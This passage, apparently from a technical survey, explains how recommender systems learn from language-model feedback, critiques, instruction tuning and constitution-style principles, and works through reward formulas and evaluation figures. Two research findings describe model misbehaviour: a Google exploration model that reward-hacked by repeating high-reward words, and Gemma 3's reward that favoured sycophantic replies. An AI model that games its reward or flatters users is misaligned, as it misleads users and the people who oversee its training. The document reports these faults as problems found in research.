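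*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Kuaishou system that extracts more from behaviour without collecting extra questionnaire answers. It addresses cases where signals conflict, such as a video that people watch to the end but don't like or share. The model predicts both a score and the score's uncertainty, and training gives more weight to pairs of videos with high uncertainty. Across three million samples, uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between behavioural signals and questionnaire answers. In offline tests, adding the method to EASQ raised the share of cases with a correct top result from 48.5% to 53.1%. In a live test, it also increased watch time and likes, but the published measures don't include questionnaire answers. A platform could presumably use the same uncertainty to decide which videos to ask about.

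### Starting from reasons

A satisfaction score doesn't show what the recommender should change. Shape Your Feed, the Meta system by Xu and colleagues, also collects users' reasons. A language model reads the post and suggests specific complaints, which appear as buttons. Under the video of councillors shouting, these might include "too confrontational" and "council politics", so one tap could show whether the user objects to the tone or the topic, which "not interested" doesn't. Users can also type or speak their preferences.

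Another language model adds each piece of feedback to a written profile. It merges duplicates, strengthens recurring preferences, removes contradictions and adds related interests. Unlike RecBot's Parser, it receives a record of the user's earlier requests, so it may detect an earlier misreading. Adding related interests is riskier because it puts preferences in the profile that the user never stated.

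When the feed loads, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scores all the candidates against the profile in one step. Posts that fit get positive scores, and posts that the user wants to avoid get negative ones. The system then removes every post that scores below a threshold τ and orders the rest by a blend:

final score = α × fit with profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The table applies this to a user who wants less outrage and more local news, with invented scores and α set to 0.2.

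| Video | Fit with profile | Predicted engagement | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Parents shouting about a school closure | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Cat falls off a sofa | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Calm explainer on the council's budget | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

With τ at −0.5, the post about shouting parents is removed, however engaging it is. The celebrity feud post stays, and it ranks first unless α is above about 0.35, when the explainer overtakes it. Pruning therefore removes clear violations, but the ranking of milder ones still depends on the weight α. RecBot could filter only on attributes that a program can check exactly, such as price. Shape Your Feed can filter on outrage, but if the model wrongly flags a post, the user never sees it.

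### From judge labels to user actions

Explicit feedback was too scarce to train the scoring model from scratch, so Xu and colleagues trained it in two stages. In the first, several large language models judged whether posts matched users' profiles, and their majority vote became the label for supervised fine-tuning. This stage used no real user feedback.

The second stage used DPO. Some preferred and rejected outputs came from real actions, such as tapping "Show less" or dismissing a post, and the judges supplied others where users had given no signal. The team repeats this stage as new feedback arrives. Each example also includes a short explanation, written by the language model Llama 4 Maverick, of why the user or the judges were right. When a user only dismisses a post, this explanation is a guess. The model may learn that the user objected to the topic when they actually objected to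 the tone, which brings back the ambiguity that the suggested complaints were meant to remove.

The team tested each stage on posts the judges had labelled. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high.

| Version of the scoring model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 47.1% | 60.2% | 53.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.2% | 74.9% | 77.0 |
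| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.5 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the judges. Since the judges also labelled the test, the score measures how well the small model learned their verdicts, but not how often those verdicts were right. DPO added 2.5 points, though its benefit may be larger, because the model earns no points on this test for learning where users disagree with the judges.

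### Why 95.8% accuracy says little

Xu and colleagues also tested the final model on 1,029 cases labelled by people. Its accuracy was 95.8%, its precision 75.6% and its recall 74.7%. These figures imply that only about 87 of the cases were matches, so the high accuracy mostly reflects correctly identified non-matches.

Let m be the share of cases that really match the user's profile. The model misses 25.3% of them, which produces errors of 0.253m. It finds 0.747m, and since these make up 75.6% of everything it marks as a match, the false alarms come to 0.747m × (0.244 / 0.756), or about 0.241m. All errors together make up 4.2% of cases:

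0.253m + 0.241m = 0.042

This gives m ≈ 0.085, so about 8.5% of cases were matches. In whole numbers, the figures fit 87 matches exactly:

| | Model answers "match" | Model answers "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| Real match | 65 | 22 |
| No real match | 21 | 921 |

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 87.0% to 95.8%, but a program that always answered "no match" would score 91.5%, with 942 of the 1,029 cases correct. The trained model makes 43 errors, compared with 87 for that program, so the improvement is real but much smaller than it appears from the 95.8% figure alone.

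The F1 score of 75.1 is more informative. The model misses about one in four real matches, and about one in four of the matches it reports is wrong. With only 87 real matches, even the recall figure is uncertain by about plus or minus nine percentage points. Training still helped a great deal. An untrained model with 70 billion parameters found only 43 of the 87, for an F1 of 60.6.

The abstract reports an even higher accuracy, 98.85%, measured against the judges' labels. By the same calculation, only about 3% of those cases were matches, so always answering "no match" would score about 97%. For the untrained version, the published figures imply that about 15% were matches. The rows therefore don't seem to describe the same mix of posts, which makes the increase in F1 from 53.0 to 77.0 harder to interpret.

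### A live test without free text

Meta tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. The test and control groups could both give reasons for rejecting a post, but the control group had only fixed options such as "spam". A third group received the new buttons without the system that acts on them.

| Change from the existing system | New buttons only | Full system |
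|---|---|---|
| Taps on the controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74% |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.03% | +0.16% |

All four changes were statistically significant for the full system, but only the increase in taps was significant with the buttons alone. When users saw both kinds of button, they chose the tailored reasons 76% of the time.

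Meta limited the test to these buttons so that differences in the interface wouldn't affect the comparison. Nobody typed or spoke a request, so the test didn't measure how well the system handles free text. A suggested complaint is much easier to process, because a language model wrote it and the user only confirmed it. When someone types "enough of these council fights", the system has to work out what they mean.

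The system also does little for people who never give feedback. A survey model can predict satisfaction for someone who has never answered a survey, but Shape Your Feed's scoring model needs a profile to compare each post with, even though it learns how to make that comparison from everyone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that users who rarely use the controls mostly get the ordinary feed.

### When a reward model damages the recommender

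Google tried training a language model to maximise predicted user approval on a short-video platform, but the results were poor. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. The language model took two of a user's interests and suggested a topic the user hadn't yet explored, and an ordinary recommender then picked videos from that topic.

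The team had fine-tuned the model on fewer than 8,000 examples. Some of its suggestions had no clear connection to the user's interests, but adding more viewing histories risked making it repeat familiar patterns. The team therefore trained a reward model on users' behavioural responses to the suggestions, such as clicks and viewing time, instead of words, and applied reinforcement learning.

After 5,000 training steps, the share of the language model's outputs in the required format fell from over 99% to 2%. The model also learned which words earned high rewards, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys", and produced them repeatedly. The reward model could estimate how popular a topic would be, but it didn't account for everything else a valid answer needed.

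The team kept the two jobs in separate models. The original novelty model now generates five times as many topics, with a setting that makes them more varied. An alignment model, trained on the combined responses of many users, scores these topics and keeps the best. Its scores never change the novelty model's weights, so they can't destroy that model's formatting or vocabulary. The alignment model can still select poor topics, but only from those the novelty model generates. Both models run in advance and the live system looks up the stored result, so the extra computation doesn't slow the feed.

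In live tests, users watched more of the recommended content with the new system than with the novelty model alone, though the recommendations were slightly less novel. The new system still showed a higher share of unfamiliar topics than any other recommender the team compared it with on the platform. Training the alignment model for much longer made the results worse, probably because the model began to memorise past responses.

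The number of different interests that people engaged with rose most among the most active users. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because active users supply more of the alignment model's training data. TikTok's weights address a similar imbalance in surveys, and giving each user equal weight in the alignment model's training might also reduce the imbalance there.

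## Reinforcement learning guided by written critiques

A survey answer or a judge's verdict is usually reduced to a single number before it is used to train a recommender. A written critique can also specify what to change, which shortens the search for a better recommendation. In VerRec, a system that Chen and colleagues built at Tencent and two universities, a simulated user criticises each recommendation during training, and the recommender revises it before any reward is calculated.

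### What a critique adds

A book in the wrong genre and a book the reader has already finished can receive the same low reward, although they need different corrections. A critique that tells them apart can make the search for a good recommendation much shorter. Suppose a good recommendation must match the reader on three attributes, each with ten possible values. If the only feedback is whether the whole recommendation is right or wrong, the recommender may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If each critique identifies the first wrong attribute, the recommender needs at most about 30 attempts.

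*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) makes this argument for problems with many steps and tests critiques on maths questions. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model with 7 billion parameters still failed about 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. The team then asked it to revise its wrong solutions. When told only that a solution was incorrect, the model solved 7% of these questions, and adding the right answer to the prompt didn't help. With a step-by-step critique, it solved 55%. A critic of book recommendations, though, has to guess at someone's taste instead of locating errors in a maths solution.

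### How VerRec uses a simulated critic

VerRec's recommender is a language model with 3 billion parameters that has already had supervised fine-tuning. It represents each item as a short sequence of special tokens, and it can generate only sequences that belong to real items. Training then works as follows:

1. The recommender receives the user's history and proposes several items, eight in the best-performing setting.
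2. A larger language model plays the user. It receives up to ten of the user's past ratings, with summaries of what the user liked and disliked each time, and similar summaries of other people's reviews of the proposed item. It writes a rating from 1 to 5 and a short review.
3. The recommender receives the history again, together with its own proposal and the critique, and generates a revised item.
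4. GRPO scores the original and revised items as one group and updates the recommender.

In one of the team's examples, a simulated user has read *The Hobbit*, two *Harry Potter* books and other fantasy adventures, and the recommender suggests *Twilight*. The user rates it 2 out of 5 and asks for "less romance and more adventure". The recommender then suggests *The Lightning Thief*.

After training, the team removes the simulator. The recommender then uses only the user's history, so the critiques add no delay when a page loads.

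### Rewarding one group of four

The reward for an item y has two parts:

r(y) = r_rule(y) + r_rank(y)

The first part, r_rule, is 1 if y is the item the user actually chose next and 0 otherwise. The second part penalises wrong items, most heavily those the recommender considered most likely:

r_rank(y) = −q(y) / Σ q(y′)

For a wrong item, q(y) = 1 / log(ρ(y) + 1), where ρ(y) is the item's rank within the group. For the correct item, q(y) = 0. The sum covers the whole group. The ranks come from the probability that the recommender gives each item based on the history alone, without the critique. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage:

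A(y) = (r(y) − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the fantasy reader's next book really was *The Lightning Thief*, and the group contains two original proposals and two revisions. The correct book is a revision that ranks third. With natural logarithms, the values of q for the wrong books in ranks 1, 2 and 4 are 1.44, 0.91 and 0.62, which add up to 2.97. (Another base would give the same rewards, because it cancels out in the division.)

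| Rank | Book | How it entered the group | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Hobbit*, already read | Original | −0.49 | −0.83 |
| 2 | *Twilight* | Original | −0.31 | −0.52 |
| 3 | *The Lightning Thief* | Revision of *Twilight* | 1 | 1.71 |
| 4 | *Inkheart* | Revision of *The Hobbit* | −0.21 | −0.36 |

The rewards average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.59. Training makes *The Lightning Thief* more likely and the other three books less likely. *Inkheart* loses reward because the reader chose something else, even though it might have suited this reader very well.

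Now suppose the reader's next book was none of the four. The advantages, from rank 1 to rank 4, become −1.64, 0.04, 0.64 and 0.95. Training makes both revisions more likely, but only because the recommender had ranked them low. If *Twilight* had ranked last, it would have received the 0.95. So a revision that moves closer to the user's taste without matching the next item gets no credit for the improvement. This may happen often, since even the finished model includes the right item in its top 20 in only 4% to 8% of test cases.

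### Learning from unlikely revisions

The recommender has to learn to produce a good revision without seeing the critique. It may have been very unlikely to suggest *The Lightning Thief* from the reader's history alone. A standard correction multiplies the update by the ratio of an item's probability under the original prompt to its probability under the prompt with the critique. This ratio can be close to zero for such a book, so the recommender would learn very little from the revisions it most needs.

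VerRec instead applies a function to the probability p of each token in a revised item:

f(p) = p / (p + γ), with γ = 0.1

The function comes from Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, who trained maths models partly on solutions from a stronger model. Their models tended to reinforce the tokens they already favoured and neglect unfamiliar ones. The table shows how strongly an update can affect a token, for the same advantage, when the weight is p itself and when it is f(p):

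| Token's probability | Weight p | Weight f(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

With the plain weight, a token with a probability of 1% gets a twenty-fifth of the update that a 50% token gets. With f, the 1% token gets a slightly larger update than the 50% token.

Yan and colleagues removed the incorrect solutions from their training data, so the function amplified only good examples. Most of VerRec's revisions are probably wrong, and the function also amplifies the penalties for these. If a reader happened to choose another book, training can quickly make the model less likely to recommend an unfamiliar one that suits them.

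### Results on Amazon data

Chen and colleagues tested VerRec on three categories of Amazon reviews. The closest comparison is MiniOneRec, which also uses GRPO with rewards for accuracy and rank, but without critiques. Both systems started from the same fine-tuned model. The table shows how often the user's next item was among the top ten recommendations:

| Category | Before reinforcement learning | MiniOneRec | VerRec | VerRec's gain over MiniOneRec |
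|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell phones | 4.62% | 4.77% | 5.25% | 10% |
| Baby products | 2.34% | 2.47% | 2.79% | 13% |
| Books | 5.67% | 5.87% | 6.23% | 6% |

The relative gains are respectable, but they amount to three to five extra hits per thousand test cases. VerRec beat MiniOneRec on every measure except the top-five score for books, where the two tied at 4.16% and another system scored 4.23%.

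VerRec considers twice as many items as it first proposes, which alone could have produced the gain. But on the cell-phone data, a version that generated the same total number of items without receiving critiques did worse. VerRec also explored a wider range of product categories during training.

The critiques made training take 1.47 times as long, but MiniOneRec needed about 1.9 times as many training steps as VerRec to reach the same reward. If the two timed runs had the same number of steps, VerRec reached that reward in roughly three-quarters of the time.

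### Bad feedback can be worse than none

The team also varied the feedback on the cell-phone data. In one version, the recommender received only "I like it" or "I do not like it", based on the user's real interactions. This worked about as well as giving no feedback, much as the word "incorrect" alone did little for the maths model.

Another version replaced each user's critique with one about the same product from a randomly chosen other user. The recommender then did worse than it did without feedback. This is good evidence that VerRec benefits from the personal content of the critiques, since a second attempt using someone else's critique did not help.

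This also requires the simulator to model the user fairly well. On the cell-phone data, its ratings differed from people's real ratings by 0.83 stars on average, a sizeable error on a five-point scale. Better simulators were associated with better recommendations in these tests, but the team compared only three.

### The words guide the search but don't set the goal

VerRec's critiques influence which items enter the group, but the reward depends on what the user chose next. In this respect, the critiques resemble potential-based shaping, which can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

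This works well when people choose what they say they want. Suppose instead that a video feed used VerRec, and the critic objected to the outrage in a video of councillors shouting. The recommender then revises its proposal to a calm explainer on the council's budget. If the user's next view was another shouting match, the recommender loses reward for proposing the explainer, however well it answered the objection, and over many such examples it would learn to recommend more videos of shouting.

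VerRec also doesn't become a system that users can correct. GRPO trains it to recommend better items from a user's history but doesn't directly train the revision step. A platform that wanted to respond to "less romance" at serving time would still need something like CTRL-Rec or RecBot.

### Keeping the critic in the loop

*MGFRec* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user at serving time as well as in training. The recommender starts with the user's history and 30 items from an ordinary recommender. It reasons about the user's interests and writes the title of a possible item, and a search returns the ten real items with the most similar titles. The simulated user then comments on the results. The recommender can go through up to six of these rounds before giving its final answer. In one example, it first searches for "Super Bowl", the simulated user asks for something more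 specific, and the next search, for championship videos, finds the right item.

The final title determines a ranking of the whole catalogue, and the reward depends on the position r of the item the user really chose next:

reward = 1 / log₂(1 + r)

Ranking the target item first earns 1, third 0.5 and seventh about 0.33. An answer in the wrong format earns −0.5. Unlike VerRec's reward, this one gives credit for a near miss. But here too, the comments only help the recommender find a target item already fixed by past behaviour. Training also skips over the simulated user's words, so the recommender learns to respond to comments but not to write them.

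In tests on films and television, the next item was among the top ten recommendations in 4.36% of cases. This fell to 4.05% without the feedback and to 3.51% without repeated searches of the real catalogue, so the repeated searches mattered more than the feedback.

When Chen and colleagues used MGFRec's simulation method in VerRec, VerRec performed worse than it did with no feedback. Every simulator used the same language model, so model size doesn't explain the result. A more likely reason is that MGFRec's simulated user receives only a list of past items, while VerRec's also receives ratings and summaries of the user's reviews. Vague comments may harm MGFRec's own recommendations less because its recommender also receives real items and can search again.

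The loop takes extra time because every recommendation can require several rounds of generated text. Its advantage is that a real person could, in principle, replace the simulated user and comment on the items directly.

### Learning reasons from real reviews

*Reason4Rec* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reviews written by real customers to predict how many stars a person will give an item. The system first summarises what the person praised and criticised in past reviews, then explains why the new item might or might not suit them, and finally predicts the rating. VerRec's simulator adopts the summaries from this design.

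For training, the team needed good explanations. ChatGPT wrote candidates from the user's history, and a second model checked each one against the review the person later wrote. This checker predicted the rating twice, once from the explanation and once from the real review, and compared the errors:

s = |true rating − prediction from explanation| − |true rating − prediction from review|

The team kept an explanation if s was below a small threshold (0.1 for music). For example, if the true rating was 5, and the review led to a prediction of 4.8 and the explanation to 4.75, then s = 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, and the explanation passed. If the first explanation failed, ChatGPT generated another with the true rating as a hint. The team used the explanations that passed for supervised fine-tuning, so Reason4Rec involves no reinforcement learning.

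The filter proved essential. These are the average errors in predicted stars:

| What trained the explanation step | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no explanations) | 0.553 | 0.623 |
| The reviews themselves | 0.583 | 0.638 |
| Explanations that passed the check | 0.544 | 0.603 |

Training directly on people's reviews made the predictions worse than training without explanations. Fang and colleagues note that reviews contain irrelevant details, and suspect they also mention preferences that nobody could infer from the person's history. A platform that collected real critiques would probably face the same problem.

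The filter can also accept a wrong explanation, because it selects explanations by the ratings they lead to. For example, "this reader dislikes horror" and "this reader dislikes long books" could both lead to two stars, even if only one is true.

Reviews also differ from feedback on a recommender because they record what someone thought of a product, which they may have found by searching or received as a gift. Someone who loves a book may not want more like it in their feed.

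### Critiques from real users

No published recommender appears to have been trained on critiques that its own users wrote about its recommendations. Chen and colleagues leave this to future work. One obstacle is volume, since VerRec needs up to eight critiques for every training example. Many of these are about items that no user has seen, and only a simulator can supply those.

Two deployed systems come close to training on critiques that users wrote themselves. However, Tang and colleagues trained RecBot's smaller model on simulated conversations, and Xu and colleagues trained Shape Your Feed partly on users' taps, paired with reasons that a language model wrote.

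An older system did let written comments affect the reward. For Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, annotators played customers and described how a recommended shoe differed from the one they wanted, across 10,000 pairs. The team used these comments to train a simulated shopper. The recommender earned reward for showing shoes that looked like the target, minus a penalty for breaking earlier requests:

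reward = similarity to target − λ × C

C is a second model's estimate of how likely the new shoe is to contradict something the shopper has already said. The weight λ rises during training when contradictions are too frequent and falls when they are rare. It rose at first and then settled at about 0.04, by which time the recommender had learned to avoid most contradictions.

On shoes outside the training data, the recommender found a suitable pair within ten rounds in 74% of sessions. The rate was 19% for reinforcement learning without the penalty and 52% for a version that matched the requested attributes exactly. Some of the improvement came from using the second model to reject unsuitable shoes before showing them, rather than from the penalty. The test also left out the hardest case, in which shoppers' comments conflict with what they want, because the simulated shopper's comments always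 described the target shoe.

Chatbot developers have made more use of feedback from real users. In a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* found that users asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail, in 26.5% of their messages. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from a smaller model, Llama, had Llama revise each reply according to the user's feedback, and then trained it with DPO to prefer the revision to the original. However, the users had criticised ChatGPT's replies, so a complaint could refer to a fault that Llama's reply didn't have.

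A recommender could form pairs in the same way, treating the feed a user complained about as the rejected output and a corrected feed as the preferred one. The user's words would then help set the goal, because the corrected feed would be preferred whatever the user clicked next. The platform would still have to check that the correction did what the user asked. The chatbot researchers discarded any revision that scored lower than the original, but they relied on a reward model for the scores.

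## Instruction tuning and written constitutions

VerRec used a simulated user's words to help the recommender search for better items, but the finished system doesn't use them. In instruction tuning, developers train a language model on plain-language requests paired with recommendations that would satisfy them, so the finished model can respond to new requests when the feed loads. A written constitution instead contains standing principles, such as "prefer feeds with less outrage", which a judge model applies during training so that users don't have to repeat them.

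### Turning purchases into instructions

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced InstructRec, an early instruction-tuned recommender, in *Recommendation as Instruction Following*. Its instructions combine a user's long-term preferences, what they want at the moment, and the task, such as choosing one of ten products. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Shops rarely record what customers wanted before they bought something, so GPT-3.5 inferred it afterwards. From a history of two *Resident Evil* games, it inferred that the user "prefers horror-based games with a strong narrative". From a parent's review of a game, it extracted a wish to buy games that their son enjoys. The most specific requests were the category labels of the product the person bought next, such as gaming mice. Using 39 templates, this process produced about 252,000 instructions. An annotator checked 100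 of the generated intentions and judged that 69% reflected what the user had wanted.

In the main test, the model had to pick the user's next purchase from a list that also contained nine random products. The row for histories alone compares the model with SASRec, a standard recommender that predicts the next item from the order of earlier ones. The other rows compare it with TEM, a personalised search system.

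| Information in the instruction | InstructRec ranks the right item first | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| History | 69.5% | 66.6% |
| History and preferences inferred by GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | 50.1% |
| History and a vague request | 82.8% | 57.2% |
| History and a specific request | 92.7% | 86.7% |

The inferred preferences added almost nothing, probably because they only restated the history. The requests helped a lot, but they were based on the target product's category or on the shopper's review of it, which a real shopper wouldn't have written yet. Using random competitors also makes the task easy. When a retrieval model supplied nine competitors that were more plausible and the instruction contained only the history, InstructRec ranked the right product first in 18.4% of cases, compared with 3.6% for SASRec.

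InstructRec's training also didn't cover requests for less of something. When other researchers retrained it on film data and asked it to avoid a category, that category's share of the recommendations rose from 42% to 57%. On computer games, it rose from 53% to 70%. The model may have treated any mention of a category as a request for it. If so, it would also have recommended more outrage to a user who asked for less.

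### Training on requests for a whole list

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Controllable Recommendations* (2024), Lu, Lian and colleagues from Microsoft Research Asia and Shenzhen University trained the language model Llama 2 on requests to recommend more of a category, less of it, or a particular proportion of it.

A request for ten films needs ten answers, but a user's history contains only one correct next item. The team put that item first and filled the remaining places with SASRec's top predictions that met the request. If the request was to avoid shooter games, for example, the answer was the game the person played next, followed by SASRec's top predictions from other genres.

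Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards calculated by fixed rules instead of a judge model. The rules gave equal weight to the user's taste and to the request. If a user wants a category to fill at most a share m of a list of k items, and the list contains n items from that category, the score for following the request is

1 / log₂(max(n − km, 0) + 2)

If a list has ten items and the limit is 20%, it scores 1 with one or two items from the category, 0.43 with five, and 0.30 with ten. The model's score therefore rises as its lists get closer to the limit, even before they meet it.

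The table compares the trained model's recommendations without and with each request:

| Request | Measure | Films | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of one category | Share of the list in that category | 8% → 94% | 30% → 96% |
| Less of one category | Share of the list in that category | 38% → 11% | 54% → 6% |
| At most 20% from a category | Lists that comply | 16% → 46% | 18% → 71% |
| About 30% from a category | Lists that comply | 5% → 70% | 3% → 74% |
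| More of one category and none of another | Share of the list that meets both conditions | 8% → 50% | 29% → 56% |

The model can follow requests about proportions because it writes the list as a whole, whereas CTRL-Rec scores each item separately. Combined requests were harder, partly because the training data contained none. "Less outrage, more local news" is a combined request, so the last row is probably the best guide to how such a model would handle it.

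Following requests did little to reduce accuracy in these tests. Without a request, the user's next film appeared in the top ten 11.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% for SASRec. With a request for less of a category, the figure fell to 10.0% for films but rose from 10.0% to 11.7% for games.

However, the design of the tests limited how much accuracy a recommender could lose by following requests. The user's next item never belonged to the unwanted category, so following the request never removed the right answer. Requests for more of a category always named the next item's category, which doubled the hit rate for films and more than tripled it for games. The tests include no cases where someone asks for less of something and then chooses it anyway, such as a user who asks for less outrage and then clicks on a shouting match. A recommender that had followed the request would miss that click.

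Training also weakened some of the language model's other abilities. The film version's score on a test of school maths problems fell from 28.6% to 17.8%. This matters little for a system that only produces lists, but more for one that also has to discuss them.

### What newer systems can follow

Newer systems have a similar trade-off between following requests and predicting behaviour. In *Climber-Pilot* (2026), the request is the genre or language of the item the user chose next, so it always points towards the right answer. The paper's method found that item more often than its competitors did, but one competitor, PinRec, followed the request more closely.

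Changing a simple attribute in an instruction can completely redirect a model's output. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that recommends several types of item, including artists and episodes. When the developers changed only the type named in the instruction, all 30 candidates switched to the new type.

Looser requests are harder to score because the catalogue has no label for them. The benchmark in *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) includes requests such as "something relaxing" and counts a recommendation as correct if the user clicks, likes or saves the item. A thrilling video would therefore count as correct if the user clicked on it. In *SteerEval*, Zhou and Joachims (2026) instead test whether recommendations change as they should when someone edits a written profile, for example to avoid content that distresses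 them. They developed the test because it was unclear whether current recommenders could follow such edits.

### How Constitutional AI works

Instruction tuning depends on users making requests. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes control through user requests from control by the platform, which may want a feed to be varied, fair or safe whatever users request. A constitution can support either kind of control, because its principles can come from the platform's policy or from users' standing preferences.

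Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to train chatbots with less human labelling. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a chatbot answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies. A copy of the model criticises each reply using a randomly chosen principle, and the chatbot revises the reply. After several rounds with different principles, the developers fine-tune a model on the revised replies.

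In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of replies, and a judge model picks the reply in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle. These choices train a preference model, a reward model that learns from comparisons. Reinforcement learning then makes the fine-tuned model more likely to produce replies that the preference model scores highly.

### The same steps for a feed

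A recommender could go through the same two phases with feeds in place of replies. In the first phase, a critic might point out that two of five videos show people shouting, and the recommender would replace those videos. The developers would then fine-tune it on the corrected feeds. VerRec already revises single items in response to critiques, but its reward depends on what the user chose next, whereas here the principle would set the goal.

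The second phase could work as follows:

1. The recommender produces two feeds, A and B, for the same user.
2. The system draws a principle, such as "Choose the feed with less outrage."
3. A judge model reads a description of every video and picks a feed.
4. A preference model learns from many such choices to give each feed a score h.
5. The recommender uses h as an additional reward or as a term in its ranking score.

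A common formula for step 4 is

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(h(A) − h(B))

where σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. If the feeds score the same, the probability is 0.5. If A scores 1.1 points higher, it is about 0.75.

Step 5 is less straightforward because h describes a whole feed, while most rankers score one item at a time. One solution is to make h(A) the sum of separate item scores g(u, i), so that the ranker can use g directly:

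score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i) + w_const · g(u, i)

Like CTRL-Rec's request term, this is meant to change which feed ranks best, and w_const sets the strength of the effect. It is fast enough for a live system but can't represent a principle such as "no more than one angry video", which depends on what else is in the feed. To apply that kind of principle, the developers would have to use h to compare complete feeds, either during reinforcement learning or in a final re-ranking pass.

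This design is a proposal, but *RecRM-Bench* (2026) covers some of the same steps. It collected 68,096 requests and responses from Meituan, a Chinese platform for local services, and set evaluation criteria in six areas, including format, constraints and style. A judge model scored the responses against the criteria, and its verdicts helped produce training data for a reward model. However, the criteria test whether an assistant follows its instructions and don't describe what a good feed should contain.

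### When two principles conflict

Suppose a constitution contains the principles "Choose the feed with less outrage" and "Choose the feed with more local news". The judge compares two feeds of five videos:

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Local videos | 2 | 4 |
| Angry videos | 0 | 2 |
| Judge's choice under "less outrage" | Chosen | |
| Judge's choice under "more local news" | | Chosen |

If the system draws each principle equally often, half the labels favour A and half favour B, so the preference model learns to score the two feeds equally. If the system draws the outrage principle three times as often, A wins 75% of the comparisons, and its score should be about 1.1 points higher. The sampling rate therefore acts as a weight, even if the developers didn't intend it.

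The labels also don't record how much the feeds differ. Suppose we replace B with feed C, which has five local videos and one angry one. The judge still chooses A under one principle and C under the other, so the labels split evenly again. But a user who would reject two more local videos that came with two angry ones might accept three more that came with one.

Scoring the two qualities separately preserves this information. Let each local video add b points and each angry video subtract a points:

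h = b × local videos − a × angry videos

Feed A scores 2b, feed B scores 4b − 2a, and feed C scores 5b − a. If the user dislikes an angry video twice as much as they like a local one, then a = 2b and the scores are 2b, 0 and 3b, so C ranks first, A second and B last. Someone still has to choose a and b, but the choice is now explicit.

A principle can also be unclear in itself. He et al. point out that a judge might take "harm" to mean only physical injury in one case but include damage to reputation in another. Drawing on legal practice, they tried rewriting ambiguous rules and giving judges instructions on how to interpret them. Both methods made a panel of language models agree more consistently across 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations. A platform could similarly define outrage as "people insulting or shouting at each other", so that a calm report about a dispute wouldn't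 count. The judges might then agree, but the definition could still differ from what users mean by "outrage".

### A constitution with adjustable weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Anthropic's full constitution for its chatbot Claude into 329 criteria for separate scoring. Each criterion covers one behaviour, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback have separate scores. The experiments used 89 of the criteria.

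To find starting weights, the model being trained ranked candidate replies under the constitution and scored the same replies on each criterion. The team then fitted a weighted sum that predicted the rankings:

reward = Σⱼ βⱼ sⱼ

Here sⱼ is a reply's score on criterion j, and βⱼ is that criterion's weight. To change the model's behaviour, the researchers adjusted one or more weights, selected the candidate reply with the highest recalculated reward for each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those replies.

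Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal arguments less made three models' answers more conservative, even on political topics left out of training, while harmfulness stayed relatively stable. But a higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful, so separate weights make a conflict between goals easier to adjust but don't remove it.

For one of the models, Google's Gemma 3, the weights also revealed a fault that an overall ranking would have hidden. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward favoured replies that told users what they wanted to hear. The constitution discourages such replies, but the model's own rankings under that constitution had favoured them. The team replaced the weight with a penalty, and the trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

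In another experiment, the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference labels for a job recommendation task. Models trained with standard reward models learned the bias and also recommended films along gender lines. With the criteria-based reward, the bias changed little. The relevant criterion measured whether the model treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so the reward model had no direct way to learn a preference for the stereotype.

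For a feed, the criteria might include local relevance, insults and calm reporting of disagreements. A platform could estimate starting weights from satisfaction surveys and let users adjust them. Gaebler and colleagues warn that the criteria give no direct control over behaviour they leave out. They chose replies from fixed sets of candidates, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit errors in the scores than reinforcement learning would.

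### Turning comments into principles

Users usually write comments like "not the council again" or "why is everyone shouting?" rather than principles. Petridis and colleagues built ConstitutionMaker in 2023 to help people formulate principles for a chatbot's prompt. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *C3AI* that ConstitutionMaker's developers didn't train a model on the resulting principles or test how well the principles would steer one.

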